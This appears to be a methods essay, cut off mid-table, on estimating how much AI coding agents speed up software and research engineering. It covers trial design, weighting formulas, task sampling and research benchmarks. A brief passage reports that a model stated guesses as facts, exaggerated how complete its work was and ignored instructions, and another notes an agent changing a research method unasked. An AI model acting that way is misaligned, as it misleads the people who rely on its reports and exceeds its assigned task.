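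The work also changed. One engineer reported making larger changes "that I never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, found a similar shift among 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month these developers first used Claude Code, they worked in about 2.5 more programming languages than expected, compared with an earlier average of 0.9. Some may have adopted the agent because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language. Whether or not the agent caused the shift, the rise in pull requests can't be converted into time saved on a fixed task.

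Other workplace results vary widely. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list earlier studies with direct records of AI use that found increases in merged pull requests from a few percent to more than 60%. They also cite a two-year study of 39 developers at one company that found no change in commits. The Microsoft study is good evidence that output can rise and stay higher after developers start using agents, even at a large company with old and complex code. This counts against the idea that AI's benefit disappears outside the laboratory, though the open-source average of 0.01 might seem to support that idea.

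### A cleaner test

Maier and colleagues assign each study to one setting, so their laboratory and field results come from different studies, with different people and usually different tools. To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would need to have the same people use the same tool on both synthetic and real tasks, with the same criteria for when a task is finished.

In practice, they could recruit developers who maintain established projects and have each one do several tasks of both kinds, randomly assigning every task to AI or no AI. The quantity of interest is

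(time with AI ÷ time without AI, on real tasks) ÷ (time with AI ÷ time without AI, on synthetic tasks)

A value of 1 would mean that AI changes completion time by the same proportion on synthetic and real tasks. If AI cut the time by 40% on synthetic tasks and 10% on real ones, the value would be 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

Deciding when a task counts as finished needs particular care, because real changes usually go through review and synthetic ones don't. The researchers could have other maintainers review both kinds of work by the same standards, without telling them which tasks involved AI. If they also recorded when each task first passed its tests, they could see how much of any gap comes from the task itself and how much from ending the timing before review.

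Even then, "real" tasks would differ from artificial ones in several ways at once. Researchers could help separate these differences by adding a third kind of task, one they invent but set in the developer's own project. If AI saved much less time on these tasks than on a small new program, the likely reason would be the codebase or the developer's knowledge of it. If AI saved less time only on the real issues, the cause would more likely be something about how real work arises, such as vague requirements.

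Such a trial would need about 25 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between the web server and METR results. It would need about 250 of each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between a 40% saving on synthetic tasks and an 18% saving on real ones. Both estimates assume that times would vary as much as they did in METR's first trial.

A company introducing a new tool could make this comparison more cheaply by offering the tool to a random half of its developers, as Microsoft did in 2022, and asking some people from each half to complete a few standard tasks. Comparing their times with the change in pull requests would show how well the timings predict the tool's effect on ordinary work at that company. The tasks and pull requests would have different completion criteria, but the people and the tool would be the same.

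## Calculating an effect for a whole body of work

A company or a forecaster usually wants one figure for a whole job, but AI's effect differs from one kind of work to another. To get a single figure, they can divide the target body of work into types and combine the results:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ

Here *r*ₖ is the time that work of type *k* takes with AI divided by the time it takes without AI, and *w*ₖ is that type's share of the total hours the work would take without AI. The symbol Σ means adding up the products of *w*ₖ and *r*ₖ for all types. The sum, *R*, is the ratio for the whole body of work, and *R* − 1 is the proportional change in its completion time.

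The table illustrates the formula with 100 hours of work. The result is not an estimate, because the hours are invented, the ratio for other work is an assumption, and the remaining ratios come from trials of tools from different years: the web server trial (2022), the Google trial (2024) and METR's first trial (early 2025).

| Type of work | Hours without AI | Ratio (*r*) | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
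| Greenfield | 10 | 0.442 | 4.4 |
| Unfamiliar existing code | 20 | 0.79 | 15.8 |
| Familiar mature code | 50 | 1.19 | 59.5 |
| Other work | 20 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| Total | 100 | 0.997 | 99.7 |

AI saves almost ten hours on greenfield work and unfamiliar code but adds nearly as many on mature code. If we replace 1.19 with 0.82, METR's estimate for the ten developers who returned in late 2025, *R* falls to 0.812, a saving of 19%.

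The greenfield ratio has much less influence than the mature-code ratio. Even if AI finished all the greenfield work instantly, the total in the table would fall only from 99.7 hours to 95.3. Varying the mature-code ratio across the confidence interval from METR's first trial (1.02 to 1.39) changes *R* from 0.91 to 1.10. In this example, a better estimate from the web server task could hardly change the answer, because half of the hours go to a type of work that the task leaves out.

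### Why the weights are hours without AI

Averaging over tasks instead of hours can give a very different result. Suppose the 100 hours consist of ten tasks of each type, with greenfield tasks taking one hour each and mature-code tasks taking five. If every task counts equally, the average ratio is 0.86, which suggests a 14% saving, but the total time falls by only 0.3%. The average overstates the saving because AI helps most on the shortest tasks.

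The weights also have to describe the work as it would be without AI. A company that looks at its current timesheets will see hours that AI has already changed. In the example, mature code takes up 60% of the hours with AI, up from 50% without it, and greenfield work only 4%. Putting those shares into the formula gives an *R* of 1.06, a slowdown that didn't happen. With *v*ₖ as the shares of hours with AI, the right calculation is

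*R* = 1 ÷ Σ (*v*ₖ ÷ *r*ₖ)

which gives 0.997 again.

Total hours depend on ordinary average times, but the ratios 0.79 and 1.19 come from regressions on the logarithm of time. Google's ordinary averages give a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.79, which would move *R* from just below 1 to just above it.

### What the formula assumes

Researchers often list reasons a result might not generalize without stating the assumptions under which it would. In *External Validity: From do-calculus to Transportability across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) suggest that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because a stated assumption invites criticism. The weighting formula assumes that AI's effect is similar within each type of work, that the experiments have sampled every type, and that the mix of work stays the same.

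The tasks studied must have the same average ratio, weighted by hours, as the other tasks of that type, though individual tasks can differ. This condition fails when people choose which tasks to give to AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that AI made seven of METR's technical staff about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code. Suppose AI makes someone 10 times as fast on such tasks, and coding takes up half of their hours. Applying that multiple to all their coding gives an *R* of 0.55. If only a fifth of their coding hours resemble the tasks people hand to Claude Code, and AI has no effect on the rest, *R* is 0.91.

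A similar problem affects Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They combined an 80% time saving per task with the finding that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks in an occupational database, weighted by wages. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) objects that each entry in the database covers many different tasks. Claude may translate a paragraph in a fifth of the time without saving a professional translator 80% of the time on all translation work. Applying a web server result to all greenfield work also assumes that the saving on one task holds for the whole category.

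The formula also treats types of work as separate. If writing code faster gives colleagues more to review, the ratio for other work should be above 1.

### Bounds for work that nobody sampled

Often nobody has measured AI's effect on some of the work. Leaving that work out of the calculation amounts to assuming that AI affects it as much as the rest, and giving it a ratio of 1 assumes that AI has no effect on it. Both are guesses, so it's more informative to calculate a range. Let *K* be the sum of *w*ₖ*r*ₖ over the types with data, and let *u* be the share of hours without data. If the ratio for the unsampled work lies between *L* and *H*, then

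*K* + *uL* ≤ *R* ≤ *K* + *uH*

A ratio can't be negative, but it has no upper limit, so the researcher has to justify the choice of *H*. The table uses 0.4, slightly below the web server result, and 1.4, about the top of the interval from METR's first trial. The hours come from the earlier example.

| Work with data | *K* | Unsampled share (*u*) | Range for *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield only | 0.044 | 90% | 0.40 to 1.30 |
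| Everything except mature code | 0.402 | 50% | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Everything except greenfield | 0.953 | 10% | 0.99 to 1.09 |

Someone who knows only the greenfield result can't tell whether AI cuts the total time by 60% or adds 30%. The width of the range is *u* × (*H* − *L*), so a researcher can narrow it by sampling more of the hours or by finding evidence for tighter limits.

It can also help to work out the ratio at which the conclusion would change. If only mature code lacks data, AI saves time overall as long as the ratio for mature code is below about 1.20. A manager who can't estimate that ratio may still be confident about whether it is above or below 1.20.

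When developers supply their own tasks for an experiment, any tasks they withhold are also unsampled work. METR asked whether developers withheld tasks, but calculating a bound on the overall effect requires the number of hours those tasks would have taken without AI. A few withheld tasks of twenty hours each can affect the bound more than dozens of short ones.

### When AI changes the mix of work

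The formula compares two ways of doing the same work, so it leaves out any benefit from switching to work that AI has made faster. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the conditions under which

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

All three are multiples, so 1 means no gain. The gain on old tasks is 1 ÷ *R*, using weights from the work people did before AI. The gain on new tasks is the time people's current work would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.

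The same inequality appears in cost-of-living economics, with last year's and this year's shopping baskets in place of old and new tasks.

METR gives the example of an engineer whose code changes take one hour with AI instead of five. AI saves 40% of the time on the old tasks and 67% on the new ones, which correspond to gains of 67% and 200%. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, it rises by 124%.

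The figure 1 ÷ *R* is a lower limit only if people choose their work well and doubling everything they produce doubles its value. Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that AI never makes a task take longer. The illustrative 1.19 for mature code breaks that assumption. A developer who knew that AI slowed such work would stop using it there, which would lower *R* from 0.997 to 0.90 even if the tools did not improve. People who misjudge where AI helps may also move their time towards the wrong tasks, and the value of their work could then rise by less than 1 ÷ *R*.

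How much people gain by switching depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, measures this with the elasticity of substitution, *ε*. At zero, people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. At 1, they keep dividing their time as before, and above 1 they move time towards the work that AI has sped up. If AI makes a share *s* of the original hours *β* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

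((1 − *s*) + *sβ*^(*ε* − 1))^(1 ÷ (*ε* − 1))

When *ε* is zero, this equals 1 ÷ *R*. As *ε* approaches 1, it approaches *β*^*s*. The table shows how much output increases when AI makes one kind of work five times as fast and that work takes up 10% of people's time.

| Elasticity of substitution | If the 10% was measured before AI | If the 10% was measured with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
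| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

The same speedup and the same share of time can therefore mean a gain of 9% or 40%. A company can estimate *ε* by comparing how people divide their time before and after adopting AI. Cunningham warns that a single value of *ε* may not describe a very large speedup, because people may start doing a kind of work only once it becomes quick enough.

In Cunningham's example, someone spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. By the measure of new tasks, that person now does about sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if they would never have spent eight hours on those reviews, they have gained much less than a second working day. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Epoch AI likewise treats the time its Codex contributors' output would have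 taken without AI as an upper bound, since without AI they would have built less or built it differently.

A change in output can also show that the mix of work has changed. METR (2026) considered the case where Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. If they had kept the same mix of work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of everything, including code. An eightfold increase therefore implies a shift towards code, if hours stayed the same and a line still represents as much work as before. If the researchers kept dividing their time equally between coding and other work, their total output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. METR reports a factor above 2 for every model it considered.

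That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about lines of code, which METR states openly. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted agents changed more than eight times as many lines but published only about 20% more releases. If the extra code at Anthropic were worth only twice the old amount, the same calculation would give √2, or about 1.4.

### Tasks as a random sample

The ratio for each type of work comes from a few tasks, and a different selection might have given a different ratio. The calculation so far does not account for this. The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1956) argued that researchers should sample the situations in an experiment as carefully as they sample the people, an approach he called representative design. For software, this means drawing tasks from the target body of work instead of writing tasks to suit the experiment.

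Psychologists who study language ran into the statistical side of this problem when they studied words. *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016) explains Clark's 1973 finding that if an analysis ignores the differences between words, the chance of a false positive approaches certainty as the number of participants grows. Suppose AI speeds up half of all programming tasks, slows down the other half, and has no effect on average. With enough participants, a trial of one task will almost always find a significant effect that is real for that task but doesn't hold for programming in general.

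Giving both groups the same tasks doesn't prevent this. Chang and Lane invent two sets of ratings for ice cream and cake, each in the same three flavours. Each participant's average ratings are the same in both sets, so an analysis of those averages finds an equally strong preference for ice cream (p = 0.001). In the first set, ice cream leads by 1.7 to 3.3 points in every flavour. In the second, it leads by 6.3 points in one flavour and trails by 1.3 in another. When the analysis also treats the flavours as a sample, the p-value is 0.02 for the first set and 0.18 for the second. In a coding trial, the flavours correspond to tasks and the two foods to working with and without AI.

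*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) recommends mixed models, which can estimate how much an effect varies between people and between tasks, and include both kinds of variation in the confidence interval.

The size of the problem depends on how much AI's effect varies. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio *r* varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4. About two-thirds of tasks would then have ratios within a factor of 1.5 of the typical one. If researchers drew *m* tasks at random and measured each perfectly, using unlimited participants, the 95% range for the typical ratio would be

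observed ratio × *e*^(±1.96 × 0.4 ÷ √*m*)

The table assumes that the observed ratio, averaged on the logarithmic scale, is 0.442.

| Number of tasks | Range for the typical ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.31 to 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.41 to 0.48 |

With one task, a 56% saving is compatible with a typical saving of anywhere from 3% to 80%. Adding participants barely narrows this range. If a trial of 70 people adds a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the range runs from a 6% increase in time to an 82% saving. Quadrupling the number of participants narrows it only to savings of between 1% and 80%.

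The value of 0.4 is an assumption, and it can't be checked with a trial of one task. The logarithms of the ratios from the web server, Google and first METR trials have a standard deviation of about 0.5, but those trials also differ in people and tools, and each ratio has some error. If the true value were 0.2, the range for one task would be 0.30 to 0.65. If it were 0.6, the range would be 0.14 to 1.43, which includes a substantial slowdown.

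All these ranges also assume that the researchers drew their tasks at random. Peng and colleagues didn't, and their task probably suited Copilot unusually well, so its ratio may be lower than the typical one for a reason the calculation doesn't include. The weighting formula also requires the ratio for total hours, which differs slightly from the typical ratio. If effects vary symmetrically on the logarithmic scale and don't depend on a task's length, a typical ratio of 0.442 corresponds to about 0.48 for total hours, because a slowdown adds more time than an equal proportional speedup removes.

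Having few tasks also limits an experiment's chance of detecting an effect. When every participant responds to the same items, adding participants raises that chance only up to a maximum, which can be low (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014, *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*). For example, if AI typically saves 20% and the standard deviation between tasks is 0.4, an experiment with five tasks has at most about a 24% chance of a significant result, however many people take part. With 25 tasks, the maximum is about 80%.

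Repeating an experiment with the same tasks doesn't solve the problem either. Psychologists once built a large literature on the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all of it used a single set of items that later turned out to be highly unrepresentative, according to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015). The paper recommends using new items when repeating a study. Google partly did this when it designed a new task instead of reusing the web server task, but it also changed the people and the tools.

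Comparing types of work requires several tasks of each type. Wells and Windschitl describe studies that disagreed about whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. Most had used one child and one adult. When researchers filmed 14 people in each of three age groups, a randomly chosen eight-year-old seemed more credible than a randomly chosen adult about half the time. Similarly, comparing one web server with one logging service shows little about greenfield and brownfield work in general.

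Some researchers reject the goal of representing a wider population of items. Simonsohn (2025, *Stimulus Plots*) argues that psychologists should instead choose items to test whether an effect has the cause they propose, and that five to ten items can often be more than enough. One study Simonsohn reanalysed used 20 pairs of scenarios and asked people whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret. The average supported the hypothesis, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect.

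This advice suits a researcher who wants to know why AI helps with some tasks and not others. Five matched pairs of tasks, for example, might show that missing documentation reduces the benefit. Estimating the hours saved across a company instead requires tasks that represent the company's work. Simonsohn's recommendation to report the result for every item is useful in either case. A reader who sees 25 separate ratios can tell whether AI helps a little with everything or a great deal with a few tasks, and can reweight the ratios for a different mix of work.

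### When reweighting can't rescue a study

Pearl and Bareinboim use the term transportability for the question of when an effect measured in one population can be used to calculate the effect in another where nobody has run the experiment. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. The formula for *R* does the same with types of work in place of age groups.

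The calculation can go wrong if researchers group people by something that is only correlated with the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that nobody recorded age but the researchers know each person's language skills, which tend to improve with age. If New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the two cities may differ in skill but not in age. In that case, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment, and weighting it by skill would introduce an error.

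The size of a repository could mislead in the same way. Suppose AI's ratio is 1.2 in projects with many unwritten standards and 0.8 in projects with few, whatever their size. In a study, 80% of the hours in large repositories are in projects with many unwritten standards, so the average ratio for large repositories is 1.12. At the company that wants to use the result, only 20% are, so the true ratio for its large repositories is 0.88. Reweighting by size would predict a 12% slowdown in those repositories, where AI actually saves 12%. Nobody could detect the mistake from the study's data on size and completion time, so somebody has to know, or find out, why size was related to the effect.

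Features that AI changes also make poor categories. An agent may turn a ten-line fix into a fifty-line one, so a researcher who sorts finished tasks by lines of code will put similar tasks into different groups depending on whether the developer used AI. Within each group, the tasks done with AI are then no longer comparable to those done without it, even though the assignment was random. Researchers can avoid this by sorting tasks by what developers recorded before the assignment, such as a forecast of how long each would take.

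Even a study with the right categories may have too few tasks in an important one. If 19 of its 20 tasks are greenfield and one involves mature code, reweighting can give that one task half the total weight. If effects vary as much as in the earlier calculation, that task alone would leave an uncertainty of roughly ±0.4 in *R*. If the study has no mature-code tasks, reweighting can't supply the missing ratio, and the researcher can only put bounds on *R*.

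The study and the target can also differ in time. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) includes the case of an experiment from several years ago whose population has since changed. Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of tasks or people if the effect within each group has stayed the same. A new tool changes the effect within each group, so no weighting of the 2022 web server data can show what a 2026 coding agent would do, even for a company that writes only web servers.

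## Choosing tasks that represent research engineering

Researchers need to know what a job consists of and how many hours each part takes before they can draw tasks from it at random. Good data on this are scarce for research engineering. METR asked technical workers in a May 2026 survey how they divided their work time between activities, but it has not analysed the answers. The answers may also be unreliable. When METR screened the responses for errors, the most common error by far was an impossible division of time, such as minimum shares that added up to 150% or more.

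Records of real projects show which activities the work includes, though not how long each takes. For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected sessions in which researchers worked on their own projects with AI agents. They sorted the work into seven stages: surveying the literature, designing experiments, preparing data and software, coding, running experiments, analysing results and writing. Researchers moved back and forth between stages, for example returning to the literature after an experiment. But the sessions leave out meetings and anything the researchers did without an agent, so an organisation that wants a representative sample of tasks has to record how its own engineers spend their time.

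### Features that are easy to lose

Knowing a private, changing codebase can make a task many times shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave outside contractors real issues from one of METR's internal repositories. On the four issues with times for both groups, contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If an AI tool let anyone make that fix in 30 minutes, it would save the contractor 63% of the time, but the maintainer would take six times as long as without it. A sample therefore has to match each task with the kind of person who would normally do it.

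Research engineers also often start without a clear goal. Someone may ask why a new model has become worse at arithmetic, and the engineer has to decide what to measure before trying to fix it. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that real AI research may not have a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and metrics is part of the problem.

Feedback in research engineering is slow because engineers can answer many questions only by training a model. If a change takes two hours to write and ten hours to test, halving the writing time brings the answer only 8% sooner. Feedback is also noisy, since training the same model twice can give different scores. If the standard deviation between repeated runs is as large as the improvement an engineer hopes to detect, the engineer needs about 16 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a significant result.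 Faster coding doesn't reduce that number, though a better choice of experiment might.

Research engineers share processors with colleagues, so they have to decide which experiments are worth running. They also depend on colleagues for reviews, advice and changes to shared systems. Many experiments fail, and the hours spent on them are part of the job, but a sample of only finished code changes will leave out most of those hours.

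### Four suites from 2024 and 2025

Four benchmarks for AI agents offer ready-made tasks that cover at least part of research engineering. RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning problems, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster or repairing a partly scrambled model. HCAST mixes machine learning with software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning. MLE-bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to reproduce the results of a recent AI paper without seeing its authors' code.

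| Suite | Tasks | Time a person needs | Human comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Experts with 8 hours and access to AI tools | Automatic, such as running time or prediction error |
| HCAST | 97 in METR's 2025 analysis | 1 minute to 30 hours | Professionals without AI tools | Automatic |
| MLE-bench | 75 | Under 2 hours to over 10, not counting training runs | Kaggle's public rankings | Bronze, silver or gold medal |
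| PaperBench | 20 | Several days or more | Eight people with or studying for machine learning PhDs, on four papers | 8,316 separate requirements, marked by an AI model |

The human comparisons are less reliable than they seem. HCAST's task lengths come only from successful attempts, about 286 out of 460. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues think the lengths may underestimate how long those tasks take. Experts could use AI on RE-Bench and PaperBench, so the human results don't show what people achieve without it. MLE-bench compares agents with Kaggle contestants, who often had weeks or months. The agents had 24 hours but could use newer methods.

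The suites' early scores are now out of date. In October 2024, the best agent Chan and colleagues tested won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 matched the human standard in 40% of its RE-Bench runs and succeeded in 65% of its HCAST runs. The best agent on PaperBench scored 21.0% in April 2025. On three of PaperBench's papers, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, but the human score was the best of three attempts.

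Scores have since risen a lot, though newer results often cover only part of a benchmark. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% of all 75 MLE-bench competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six out of seven, but the researchers picked those seven from the benchmark's least complex group, so the two results aren't comparable. Lin and colleagues cite a score of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max on a cheaper version of PaperBench, which checks an agent's code without running it. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on this version and on the full benchmark. On the line they fitted, 93% corresponds to about 47% on the full benchmark, although a line fitted to o1's scores may not hold for a much stronger model.

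The next table roughly rates how far each suite includes the features of real research engineering.

| Feature | RE-Bench | HCAST | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, changing codebase | No | No | No | No |
| Unclear goals | No | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Slow, noisy feedback | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Partly |
| Limited compute | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
| Dependence on colleagues | No | No | No | No |
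| Frequent failure | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

PaperBench leaves the goal somewhat unclear because agents don't see the marking scheme and have to infer from the paper what to reproduce. MLE-bench gives agents one graphics processor for 24 hours. In Chan and colleagues' tests, agents used these resources badly, overloading the machine's memory and rarely considering how long their code would take to run. When GPT-4o had a second processor, the researchers found no sign in the logs they read that the model had tried to use it.

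The four suites represent failure only partly, because somebody already knows that each goal is achievable. People had completed every HCAST and RE-Bench task at least once, contestants had won the Kaggle competitions, and researchers had already obtained the results in the PaperBench papers. An agent can fail at such a task, but it doesn't have to decide whether to give up on an idea that may never work. That decision can save a research engineer weeks, and none of the suites tests it directly.

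### Messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure part of the gap between HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and real work. They scored the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, giving one point per factor present. The factors included irreversible mistakes, limited resources, an environment that changes on its own, and no easy way to check an answer. Tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

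Each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points after allowing for task length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length hadn't explained. Extending this trend to a research paper would put agents' success rate 47 to 96 percentage points below their rate on an average task, but most agents' rates were too low to fall that far. The trend therefore can't hold over that range, and the ratings don't show how agents would do on work much messier than the tasks tested.

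Agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that agents were not improving only at neat, well-defined problems, but even the messier tasks were tidy by the standards of research. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the ratings may predict the failures of 2026 models less well. None of the 16 factors covers how well someone knows the codebase or how long an experiment takes to run.

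A feature that makes a task messier can also affect people and agents in opposite ways. In one HCAST task, the solver had to find a fact in a collection of research files. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, although the file used a slightly different name. This is only one task, but it shows why lower human performance on messy work doesn't necessarily mean a smaller benefit from AI, since the benefit depends on how much the mess slows both people and agents.

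### Suites built from real projects

AI companies have their own research-engineering tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic's internal suite included training a language model, forecasting time series, teaching a four-legged robot by trial and error, and writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). By September 2026, recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic no longer gives these tasks much weight and didn't run them for that model.

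Anthropic now uses a test called CoBench, which is much closer to everyday work. It gives a model the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they were at some past moment. The model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and another AI model compares its answer with the engineers' answer. CoBench includes a private codebase and some of what colleagues knew, though the model can't ask them anything new. It tests diagnosis but not repair, and it leaves out problems that nobody solved.

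Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. But the company relies more on its staff's experience using the model. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. Each of these faults means users spend more time checking the model's work.

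The Mythos 5.1 system card includes findings from METR's pre-release testing. The model did very well in a contest based on training a small language model quickly, where it could measure its progress. It did worse than experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR tentatively thinks that much of AI research relies on feedback that is less frequent and takes more resources to get than the feedback in most evaluations, so engineers need more foresight and must create their own ways to check progress.

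ARE-bench, released in November 2026, applies a similar approach to projects outside the large AI companies. Lin and colleagues chose 75 requests from researchers' sessions and restored each project's files to their state just before the request, including outdated versions and failed attempts. They also gave the agent a summary of earlier decisions that still applied, then checked its work against a hidden list of requirements. They left some of these requirements unstated because a competent researcher would infer them.

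The best of seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement on 66.2% of tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 56.9%. None of the others reached 40%. Three of the weaker models succeeded on about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general standards. When they also checked whether the work followed earlier decisions and the requirements in the project's files, those models succeeded on between 28% and 40%. In one task, two agents got a failed training run working again, but one changed the research method in the process.

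Requiring perfection makes small differences between models look large. The average task has about 16 requirements. If a model has a 97% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it completes 61% of tasks perfectly. At 94%, it completes only 37%. An engineer might fix a single missed requirement in a minute, so the work could still be useful. But if the model changed the research method, the change could go unnoticed and waste weeks of experiments.

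ARE-bench is more realistic than the earlier suites, but it isn't a random sample of research engineering. Lin and colleagues kept only tasks of medium or high difficulty whose goals they could recover and whose results they could check. The tasks also came from sessions in which somebody had chosen to give the work to an agent.

### From an agent's score to a person's time

These suites mostly test AI working alone, so none of their scores measures how much AI speeds up a person's work. In the simple model from earlier, the change in completion time is *c*/*w* − *p*. A benchmark can at best estimate *p*, the chance that the AI's attempt succeeds. Even if AI succeeds on 66% of tasks, the change in completion time still depends on *c*, the time the person spends on the attempt.

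| Person's time on the AI attempt, as a share of the time by hand | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 10% | −56% |
| 50% | −16% |
| 80% | +14% |

Even the estimate of *p* may not carry over to real work. A benchmark's hidden tests show which attempts failed, but an engineer has to check each attempt. On short tasks, checking can take up most of the time the AI saves. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each solution to the internal issues, and three of the four fixes in the comparison with contractors had taken a maintainer only 5 minutes to make.

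Surveys cover people who use AI, but they record beliefs rather than measured times. METR's respondents included 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and research engineers could belong to either group. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. To estimate value, METR asked respondents, for example, how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

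Respondents' median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. The March 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they had at the time, though measurements showed that AI had slowed them down. The upward trend may be real even if each estimate is too high, but the survey can't establish whether the trend is real or whether the estimates are too high. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people doing the work.

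A similar gap appears inside Anthropic. In April 2026, its technical staff estimated on average that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that its overall research was progressing less than twice as fast. Staff may have overestimated their gains, as METR suspects, but progress also depends on things that faster individual work doesn't provide, such as processors for experiments.

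### Drawing a sample from the work itself

An organisation that wants to measure AI's effect on its research engineering can build its own sample of tasks:

1. List everything a team worked on over a period such as three months, including abandoned experiments, debugging and help given to colleagues.
2. Record the hours each piece of work took, using notes that people make at the time.
3. Group the work by length, type and how familiar it was to the person who did it.
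4. Choose tasks at random within each group, in proportion to the group's share of total hours.
5. Fix each task's scope, compute allowance and completion criterion before assigning it to AI or no AI.
6. Report what the sample excludes, with the reasons and the hours involved.

Selecting tasks at random from a complete list keeps researchers from choosing them and makes it harder for engineers to withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. Google's researchers instead designed a task that most of the company's back-end engineers could expect in their jobs, so it was plausible but not necessarily typical. If the engineers being studied already use AI, their recorded hours need the correction described in the previous section before the hours can serve as weights.

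Tasks that may be abandoned need a completion criterion that doesn't depend on success. An experiment could count as complete when it has produced enough evidence for a colleague to decide whether to continue with the idea. Without such a rule, one engineer might stop after a single disappointing run while another tries ten variations, and the difference could look like an effect of AI.

The compute allowance matters because AI can speed up work by running extra experiments. In Chan and colleagues' tests, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. An engineer whose agents launch eight training runs at once may finish sooner but use processors that colleagues needed. Both groups should have the same allowance, and researchers should report how much each group used.

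Past work is easier to sample than future work because the list of tasks is complete, but the solutions already exist. Researchers can restore the files to an earlier date, as Lin and colleagues did, and remove anything written later. But the person who did the original task can't repeat it fairly, and a colleague may know the code less well. Given the gap between METR's maintainers and contractors, a poor substitute could change the result more than AI does. Sampling upcoming work avoids this problem because the person who would normally do each task can still do it, but nobody knows in advance how long the task will take or whether it will go ahead.

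### What 48 tasks would cost

Suppose an organisation can afford 48 tasks and has divided its work into four groups. The groups and hours here are invented.

| Type of work | Share of hours | Exact allocation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools and analysis scripts | 15% | 7.2 | 7 |
| Changes to familiar research code | 25% | 12.0 | 12 |
| Running and debugging experiments | 40% | 19.2 | 19 |
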